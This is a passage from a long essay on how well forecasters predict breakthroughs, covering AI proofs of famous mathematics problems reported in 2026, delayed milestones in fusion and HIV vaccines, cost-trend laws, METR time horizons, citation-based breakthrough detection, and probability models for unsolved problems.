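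Mayland's final answers were 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, far above either base rate. The biggest reason was Hassabis's remark, though Mayland had to try to judge whether the head of an AI company was a serious person or was talking up his product. Mayland also thought there was a good chance of very powerful AI by 2040. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed, either because he had believed too much hype or because he had overestimated how hard these problems are for a machine. He thought the second more likely because the systems DeepMind was already using would not get worse.

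### What happened in 2026

In June 2026, Howlett reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for problems about fluids, in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations*. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a case in which the equations "blow up", meaning that the solution stops being smooth. A computer had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify each step of a mathematical argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

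The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. It dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers, and many mathematicians thought it the most important open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several different checking programs by the next day. Checking an important proof usually takes months, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

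Almost nobody had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved so soon. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) records that only days before, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, was 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

In January 2025, Hassabis forecast that AI would help solve a prize problem within twelve to eighteen months. About twenty months later, a rival used AI to solve the one that DeepMind was said to be working on. The forecast was therefore nearly right about the problem, but it would have misled a funder who took it to be about DeepMind.

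### How much of the error was about the science?

Part of the gap between forecasts and events came from how the questions were defined. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's prize process as "deliberately unhurried". Under the two-year rule, the institute can't recognise the solution before late 2028. The panel's question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and Mayland's forecast of 2% will get a nearly perfect score, even though an AI solved a prize problem in 2026. The median expert's 10% will also score well, but it was strangely high given that the rule made success by 2027 close to impossible. This suggests that many experts were forecasting whether the problem would be solved, rather than whether the institute would recognise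 a solution by then.

Whether Mayland or the panel scores better on the 2030 question will depend on how quickly Clay acts. If it acts soon after the two years are up, the answer is yes, and Mayland's 40% scores 0.36 against the panel's 0.64 (lower is better). If it takes seven years again, the answer is no, and the panel scores 0.04 against Mayland's 0.16. Readers also can't tell from the forecasts what the panellists believed about AI. An expert who saw a 50% chance of a solution by 2028, and then a 40% chance that Clay would confirm it by 2030, would have written 20%, but so would an expert who ignored the rules and thought AI was rather unlikely to find a solution.

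The answers for 2040 are more informative, because a delay of a few years matters much less over fifteen years. If the chance was the same every year, the median expert's 60% implies about 6% for the first year. The Navier–Stokes result came within a year of the survey's close, which is only moderate evidence against a forecast of 6%, and most of the panel probably expected the chance to rise over time. The result is much stronger evidence against the forecasts of the tenth of experts who gave 10% or less for the whole period.

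Some of the written reasons were also clearly about the science. One specialist thought that AI at the time could not do this kind of creative mathematics "at all". That may well have been true in August 2025, but the specialist was wrong to assume it would stay true in the following years. Others expected AI to need "entirely new architectures" first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many people who post a forecast on Metaculus never return to update it, so the site's estimates can be out of date. Its estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, and one of them proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Forecasts last updated in the spring did not reflect any of this. Mowshowitz guesses that the real expectation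 in November was somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did follow the news. At dinner the night before the announcement, another guest asked him whether a proof was still several years off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) says he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and cited the weaker result. He had stopped relying on the old estimate, though he didn't predict that a proof would come the next morning.

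The numbers on Metaculus also came from small groups, and they varied enough that someone could pick one to show that the crowd had been right, or badly wrong. Next to casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021), a question about a different problem, the site listed an estimate of April 2044 for the Riemann hypothesis from 65 people, with a one-in-four chance of a proof before mid-2030. Next to isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), it listed an estimate of December 2059 for the same Riemann hypothesis question, from 21 people in about November 2025. Similarly, 61 people put the next solution of any prize problem in September 2031, while 182 people who answered Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* gave it a 58% chance.

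Stale answers can't explain everything. Mowshowitz describes a fresh forecast by Claude itself, which gave a Riemann proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Some people have suggested that the problem was easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of AI, accepted this but replied that much better AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. It is hard to tell whether the problem was easier or the tools were better than forecasters expected, because a date for a proof combines guesses about both and the outcome only tests the combination. The length of the proof hardly suggests that mathematicians could have found it with a little more effort, though Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously.

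### How forecasts moved afterwards

The expert panel had been slowly raising its expectations of AI before the proofs. In the spring of 2026, its organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring survey, the median expert also predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

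Forecasts changed sharply after November. P versus NP, now the most famous open question in mathematics and computer science, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In late 2025, the 21 Metaculus users forecasting it expected an answer in September 2072. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie on a real-money prediction market on an answer before 2028, where the price rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week.

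The odds are 1 to 19 at 5% and even at 50%, so to justify the rise, a Riemann proof by November 2026 had to be 19 times more likely if P versus NP was about to be solved than if it wasn't. A trader who would have given such a proof a 3% chance if P versus NP wasn't about to be solved would have needed to give it 57% if it was. This is possible, since both results would call for the same kind of AI. Mowshowitz thinks the market overreacted, although he also says 5% had been too low. He finds the prices inconsistent too. He thinks traders gave too high a chance, 16%, to a verified answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026, and too low a chance to one in 2029 or later. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026.

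Most theorists believe the answer is no, meaning that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but their confidence deserves some caution. A contributor to *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, which covers a 2012 poll on the subject, lists three earlier questions in the same field where most theorists firmly held a view that was later proved wrong. He chose those cases to make his point, but they do show that a field can be wrong about what the answer is as well as when it will come.

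### Milestones that came late

The participants in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, so the median expert forecast was too high by a factor of 60.

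Fusion power is the best-known case of this kind. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law setting a goal of a demonstration power plant by about 2000. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a giant experimental reactor in France, they planned to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 and running the reactor on full fusion fuel in 2039. The laser in California reached ignition in 2022, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

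People forget that some forecast dates depended on funding. In 1976 US government planners drew up several timetables for fusion, each for a different level of spending. At the lowest level they expected never to build a working power plant, and actual spending later fell below that level. It would be unfair to count the faster timetables as failed forecasts, because nobody funded the programmes they described.

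The search for an HIV vaccine has a similar history. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Writers often misquote this as a promise of a finished vaccine by 1986. American researchers began testing one in people in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. In May 1997 President Clinton set a target of developing a vaccine within ten years, but almost thirty years later none has been approved. A trial in Thailand reported 31% protection in 2009, but a follow-up in South Africa found no protection, and two more large trials failed in 2021 and 2023. Meanwhile, other researchers developed a drug that does much of what a vaccine would do. Lenacapavir, which US regulators approved in 2025, prevents nearly all infections when people have an injection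 every six months.

Quantum computers are a more doubtful example. They use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. In 2002 a panel of physicists advising a US intelligence research agency set a goal of repeatedly correcting errors in a single encoded quantum bit by 2007, but laboratories achieved this only around 2021. Forecasts with probabilities have held up better. In 2015 the mathematician Michele Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption, by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. No publicly known machine can do this yet, which is consistent with his forecast for 2026. Mosca and a colleague have surveyed experts every year since 2019. Most of the 22 people in the first survey thought a code-breaking machine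 very unlikely within five years, and they were right. In the 2024 survey, the average estimate of the chance within ten years was between 19% and 34%, and nobody can score that forecast until 2034.

### Why some milestones come early and others late

The stories about fusion and HIV, like the anecdotes about Rutherford and Wright, are selected examples, so they are weak evidence of how often physical projects run late. The people who set those dates also had reasons to be hopeful. Bhabha and Heckler were promoting their programmes, and Clinton was announcing a target. The forecasters who misjudged mathematics were mostly bystanders. That difference alone could explain why the fusion and HIV forecasts were too early and the mathematics forecasts too late.

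In the tournament, the same pool of people, with the same incentives and nothing to gain from cheap hydrogen, made both kinds of mistake. This evidence comes from only a handful of questions, but it suggests that accuracy depends on something about the work as well as on who is forecasting it.

One likely difference is how long it takes to test an idea. OpenAI could run 10,000 agents on one problem, and a computer could check each step of the proof they found. In Aaronson's words, "not one of the AI results with Lean certificates has needed to be retracted". A team with a new HIV vaccine has to recruit thousands of volunteers and wait years to see who becomes infected. If the vaccine fails, the team may get only one or two more attempts in a career. Engineers have to build a reactor before they can run it, and hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines also need customers, permits and electricity,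 so better ideas shorten only part of the work.

A problem can stay open for a long time even when proposed solutions are quick to check. People could check proofs in 1859, when the Riemann hypothesis was posed, but it still lasted 167 years. Mathematicians were also poor at judging which problems would take longest. According to Carl Ludwig Siegel, a mathematician who was there, David Hilbert told an audience in about 1920 that he might live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that nobody there would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, which means that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The transcendence proof came within about ten years, Fermat's theorem took until the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis came last. The change in 2026 was a new tool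 that could make an enormous number of attempts in a field where checking was already quick.

Physical work can also progress faster than forecast. Early in 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease expert, said that a vaccine against the new coronavirus would take at least a year to eighteen months, and many specialists considered that optimistic. Regulators authorised the first one in December, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments had paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials produced results within months. Most people also recover from the coronavirus, which showed that the immune system could clear it. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, so researchers looking for an HIV vaccine have had no such example to copy.

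## Which kinds of progress can be extrapolated?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat a rule that continued current trends. That rule can only be used where there is a trend to extend. Anyone can extrapolate the price of solar panels from decades of records, but no yearly figure tracks how close researchers are to an HIV vaccine.

Prices often move smoothly because they reflect many small improvements. Solar panels get cheaper when factories slice silicon thinner, waste less of it and run bigger production lines. If one idea fails, others may make up for it, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which will work.

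### Two laws of falling cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years. In its general form, Moore's law describes any cost that falls at a constant rate over time:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aeroplanes, proposed a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles:

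cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, and three doublings cut it roughly in half.

A government that wants cheap solar power can wait if Moore's law is right, but under Wright's law costs fall only as factories make more panels, so the government can speed up the fall by buying them. Suppose, though, that cumulative output grows at a steady rate g. After t years it is e^(gt) times its starting level, and Wright's formula becomes starting cost × e^(−wgt). This is Moore's law with r = wg, so data from a steadily growing industry can't be used to tell which law is right.

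In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before a past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a later test in which Wright's law was again only slightly ahead, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. Forecasting a date with Wright's law also requires a forecast of future output.

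### How error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such projections. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + μ + a random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a bad year leaves a lasting mark, and the shocks add up. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is about

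K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which nobody can avoid. The second comes from having estimated the drift wrongly, a mistake that grows with every year of the projection. With five yearly changes to learn from, the typical error is about 1.1K one year ahead, 3.2K five years ahead and 10K twenty years ahead. (The formula leaves out a correction for very short records.)

They tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts, each based on only six years of costs. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the record well.

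Their forecast for solar panels shows how to use the method. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%. The central forecast for 2030, in 2013 dollars, is therefore

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

Based on 33 yearly changes, and with the allowance for runs of good and bad years, the typical error after 17 years is a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. So the price had roughly a two-in-three chance of being between $0.05 and $0.42 by then, and a 5% chance of being no lower than in 2013. The price fell faster than the trend. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for about $0.10 a watt. The central forecast for that year was $0.27, but $0.10 was still within the model's 95% range.

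An important limitation of the test is that Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they had not clearly improved over their whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave it out. The results are therefore better evidence that established improvement tends to continue than that a new technology will start to improve.

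### How often trends jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015; last substantially updated in 2020) looked for cases where extending a trend would have failed badly. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity has been rising by two units a year and suddenly gains 200, the jump equals 100 years of progress.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred. In 12 of the 38 trends (32%), a jump of a hundred years or more was also a clear break from the earlier pattern. Ten events caused all of these large, clear jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The group had picked trends that it thought likely to jump, so it treats 32% as an upper limit.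 *A prior for technological discontinuities* roughly counts 12 of 50 technologies as having a "big" discontinuity, and suggests that perhaps a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on the measure and the expected curve. Nuclear weapons may not have made explosive power any cheaper, so a trend in its cost might show no jump. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed the growth rate to rise.

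Many of the jumps were in records that a single project can set, such as the tallest building or the highest altitude. By contrast, a single factory barely moves the average price of a product, which may be why Farmer and Lafond found little sign of unusually extreme errors in their cost data. A funder can probably extrapolate an industry's average costs more safely than the best result anyone has achieved.

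### The effort behind a steady curve

A smooth trend can also depend on ever-increasing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared several steady trends with the research effort behind them. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold. At the 2014 rate of progress per researcher, a workforce the size of 1971's would have achieved only about 2% a year. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity (growth per researcher) halves about every 13 years.

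One objection is that this result depends on measuring progress in percentages, which counts going from two thousand transistors to four thousand the same as going from two billion to four billion. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argued that productivity across the economy rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, a falling growth rate doesn't show that each new idea adds less than the last.

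Research effort is also hard to count. Chip companies spend some of their research money on saving power and copying rivals' work rather than on fitting more transistors on a chip. Bloom and his co-authors tried several ways of counting and found a large fall in research productivity each time. Teresa Fort and colleagues, in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), examined records of US firms over more than four decades and found that patents per researcher had gone up. They concluded that the slowdown came from elsewhere in the economy. Their finding seriously challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, although a patent may not represent the same amount of progress in every decade.

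A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute. The chip trend held while companies kept increasing their research, so extending it assumes that research budgets will keep growing.

### Why a trend does not date a milestone

Even with a reliable trend, forecasters can date a milestone only if they know what level the milestone requires. The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, an evaluation group that times skilled people on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

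METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that they were now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Growth had therefore sped up from about threefold to tenfold a year. Earlier in the year, *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of spending on computing, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

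The change of pace surprised people who knew the data well. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that seven weeks later a new model was already at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66. She raised her guess to over 100. The 27 hours reported in November is closer to her first guess, but METR had changed the tasks, so it isn't a fair test of either.

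Suppose now that a milestone needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the November level, or 6.2 doublings, so the trend would get there in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. If the milestone needs ten working years, the date moves to about September 2029. In general,

change in date = doubling time × log₂(change in the required level)

A tenfold error in the required level therefore shifts the date by only one year on this trend. For solar panels, which get about 10% cheaper each year, the same error would shift it by 23 years.

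But nobody knew what time horizon a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need. Mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years, so a horizon of ten working years might have seemed a cautious assumption, and would have put the proof in 2029. The proof came out on the same day as METR's update. A proof has to succeed only once, while METR's measure requires success half the time, and skill at software is only a rough guide to skill at mathematics.

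The same trend may be far too optimistic for other work. METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

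*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If OpenAI's internal horizon grew as fast as the extrapolated one, a factor of 33 would mean a lag of about 18 months. But Naam found that it was growing much more slowly, so the lag would keep increasing.

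METR's time horizon measurements show the speed of progress more reliably than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently off. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal steps along the trend are not equally hard. For AI models, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

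### Looking for breakthroughs in publication data

Trends like these don't help find a discovery that has no trend yet. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the likely breakthroughs that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* picked by hand, and found that the picks had a poor record. Several groups have instead looked for early signs of breakthroughs in the pattern of published papers.

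The most ambitious attempt is in biomedicine. *Making Our Own Luck* (Willis) describes a method that Willis and colleagues developed at the US National Institutes of Health. They sorted about 18 million papers into roughly 50,000 topics, using a network that links papers when later papers cite them together. For 21 known breakthroughs, they then rebuilt the network year by year to see what the topic had looked like before the breakthrough won a major prize. In every case, a burst of papers had appeared on a new, fast-changing topic, and many of them quickly became influential. *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026) reports that the best single sign was the share of papers that were new to the topic since the year before. Willis reports that the signal appears five years before the discovery on average, and *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs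 in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of twelve.

The team tested the method on data from 1994 to 1997, using only papers available at the time. Eighteen topics showed the signal, and Willis counts 17 of them as having led to a breakthrough. The false alarm was a group of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its maker withdrew after researchers linked it to heart problems.

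Seventeen out of 18 is 94%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 73%. The count also depends on what qualifies as a breakthrough. One of the 17 is a set of questionnaires about quality of life with HIV, for which the team found no significant recognition. Townson reports that two of the 18 topics have not won a major award, so requiring one would lower the rate to 89%. The team also ran the method on data from 2014 to 2017. One topic it flagged in that data, a technique for imaging blood vessels in the eye, has since won a Lasker Award, a leading medical prize, but it is too early to judge most of the others.

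Willis accepts that the method may miss some breakthroughs, and a high hit rate doesn't show how many. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, a 2026 preprint, measures this for a related method, which flagged 80% of target drugs in advance and 65% at least eight years before approval. A funder using such a method would also need to know how many of the flagged topics never produced a drug.

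The signal may also come too late to be very useful. Willis's main example is leptin, a hormone that controls appetite. Researchers identified its gene in 1994 and in 1995 showed what the hormone does. The signal appeared in the data for 1996, when other scientists were already rushing to study leptin. In this case the method predicted the importance of a discovery that had already been made. A reader of the Good Science Project's newsletter, which republished the essay, objected that such a signal favours fields with enough money and people to produce a rush of papers. Willis told another reader that a group would find it difficult to trigger the signal by citing itself, but that people should still check the results.

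She proposes an experiment to test whether acting on the signal would help. A funder would identify the topics flagged between 2018 and 2023, probably about 30, choose half at random and support them for ten years at about $300 million a year. If the hit rate from the 1990s holds, about 14 of the 15 topics without extra support should eventually produce a breakthrough. Funding could hardly raise that number, so the experiment would mainly test whether it made breakthroughs come sooner.

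## How likely is success on a problem nobody has solved?

Many research problems have no trend to extend and no burst of papers to detect. A forecaster may know only how long people have worked on a problem without solving it. She can still estimate a rough probability of success from that, but her estimate depends heavily on what she assumed before looking at the record.

### Laplace's rule and what counts as a trial

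The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. What chance should this person give to a sunrise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that at the start every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The answer is then

(N + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

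Adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, gives the same answer. This is Laplace's rule of succession. If all n attempts on a problem have failed, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a human. The field of AI dates from 1956, so by the end of 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies that the field had a 50% chance of success in its first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

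The 91% also depends on how long a trial lasts. With two-year trials it becomes 83%, and with one-month trials 99%. Trial length matters much less after a long run of failures. After n failed trials, the chance of success within the next m is m ÷ (n + m + 1), which gives about 20% for AGI by 2036 whether the forecaster counts years or months. But the estimate rose to 71% when Davidson counted each year of work by one researcher as a trial, because he expected far more of these researcher-years after 2020 than before.

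### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's repair is to replace the 50% with something more sensible. The forecaster looks at several reference classes and chooses a chance of 1 in N for the first trial. She also chooses a number v, which he calls the number of virtual successes, to express how firmly she holds that view. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

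Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson kept v at 1 but preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 for AGI. After 64 years of failure this falls only to 1 in 364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries has little reason to change her mind in that time. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%.

He called such estimates semi-informative priors because they use reference classes and common sense but leave out evidence of how close researchers are to the goal. After combining several ways of counting trials, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Anyone forecasting AGI today would rely mostly on what AI can already do, which his estimate leaves out.

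A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objected that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined, let alone something with a sensible probability. The objection is fair, because research is rarely a series of separate attempts. Davidson argues that the trials are only a device, and that the belief they produce about the total effort needed is what matters. A forecaster can also state that belief directly.

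### A problem of unknown difficulty

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt models each problem as having a difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it. Nobody knows D in advance. Researchers get nothing until their combined effort reaches D, and then they have the whole solution.

Suppose a forecaster can't say even roughly how large D is, only that it lies between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. Cotton-Barratt proposes that she treat each doubling within this range as equally likely to contain D. This is a log-uniform prior, and its density at D is 1 ÷ (D × ln(y/x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up the density from x to z gives

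chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If researchers have spent z without success, D must be greater than z, so only the range from z to y is left. The chance that they succeed by the time they have spent a larger amount, z′, is now

ln(z′/z) ÷ ln(y/z)

For example, let x be 10 units of effort and y be 10,000. At the start, the chance of success within 100 units is ln 10 ÷ ln 1,000, or one in three. Suppose that researchers spend the 100 units in vain. The chance that the next 100 succeed is

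ln 2 ÷ ln 100 ≈ 15%

If those fail too, the next 100 have about a 10% chance of success. The lower limit x no longer affects this chance, because the researchers have already passed it.

If a forecaster has no idea even of a problem's scale, and so can't name an upper limit on the effort it needs, Cotton-Barratt suggests a Pareto prior, which has a long tail and no upper limit. After z units of failed effort, one more unit has about an α/z chance of success, where α describes how easy such problems tend to be. The log-uniform prior, with upper limit y, gives a chance of 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). In both models, the chance per unit falls as failed effort builds up.

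Under the Pareto model, each doubling of effort has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), however long people have already failed. If α is 1, that chance is 50%, which is also what Laplace's rule gives after many failures. Davidson's v plays the same role as α, so half a virtual success gives about 29% per doubling. Forecasters cannot derive α from first principles. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a broad class of solved problems, but thinks most people will find it easier to guess an upper limit.

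### When the problem may be impossible

A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he should expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that his model assumes a solution exists. If one may not exist, the forecaster should multiply the model's answer by the probability that one does.

She has to use the current probability, because failure is also evidence of impossibility. Suppose that in the example the problem had a 50% chance of being impossible at the start. If it is solvable, the first 100 units had a two-in-three chance of failing, and if it is impossible, they were certain to fail. The chance that it is solvable is now

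(0.5 × 2/3) ÷ (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) = 40%

The next 100 units therefore succeed with a chance of 40% × 15%, or about 6%. The possibility of impossibility makes more difference as the work goes on:

| Effort already spent in vain | Chance that doubling it succeeds: log-uniform | Log-uniform, with a 50% chance of impossibility at the start | Pareto, α = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 6% | 14% |
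| 1,000 | 30% | 8% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 9% | 14% |

The simple log-uniform model puts the probability of success by 10,000 units at 100%, so the estimated chance of success in the next doubling rises as the researchers approach that limit. This is a flaw in the model, and a funder who took the 100% literally would spend heavily on a hopeless project. Including a chance that the problem is impossible to solve removes most of this false optimism.

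Even in mathematics, some tasks have no solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 50 open problems that ask AI to find an object with certain properties. The set's creators estimate that no such object exists for 10 to 40% of the problems. The paper's own test avoids most of this difficulty by accepting either a proof or a disproof, although a few statements might be impossible to settle either way.

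### From one problem to a whole field

Before any work begins, each doubling of effort in the example adds ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of success. Going from 10 units to 20 adds as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, so the returns are logarithmic. For a single problem, this pattern describes only the forecaster's ignorance of which unit of effort will solve it.

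In a field with many problems, the actual results can follow the same pattern. Suppose ten problems need about 1 unit of work each, ten need about 10 and ten need about 100. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 units of work on the first ten solutions, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore yields about ten more solutions. If hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, the benefits grow in the same way.

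Researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which they divide their effort equally among all problems. If returns were logarithmic, doubling total effort would halve the value of an extra unit. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, that value fell by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total effort. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic prediction of 2. He excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because their returns arrive in a single jump.

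If effort in a field grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt points out that in 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred logarithmic returns from his observation that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the US have followed a similar pattern, though there are other possible explanations. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also describes steady growth.

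This evidence depends on what people count as a discovery, as does the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find. The pattern is also weaker at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic growth in mature fields but faster growth, roughly with the square root of effort, in young ones. Not all funders use the logarithmic rule. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy modelled the returns of the charity recommender GiveWell with a flatter curve, on which doubling the spending cuts the value of an extra dollar by about 23%, compared with 50% under the logarithmic rule.

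### What an extra dollar changes

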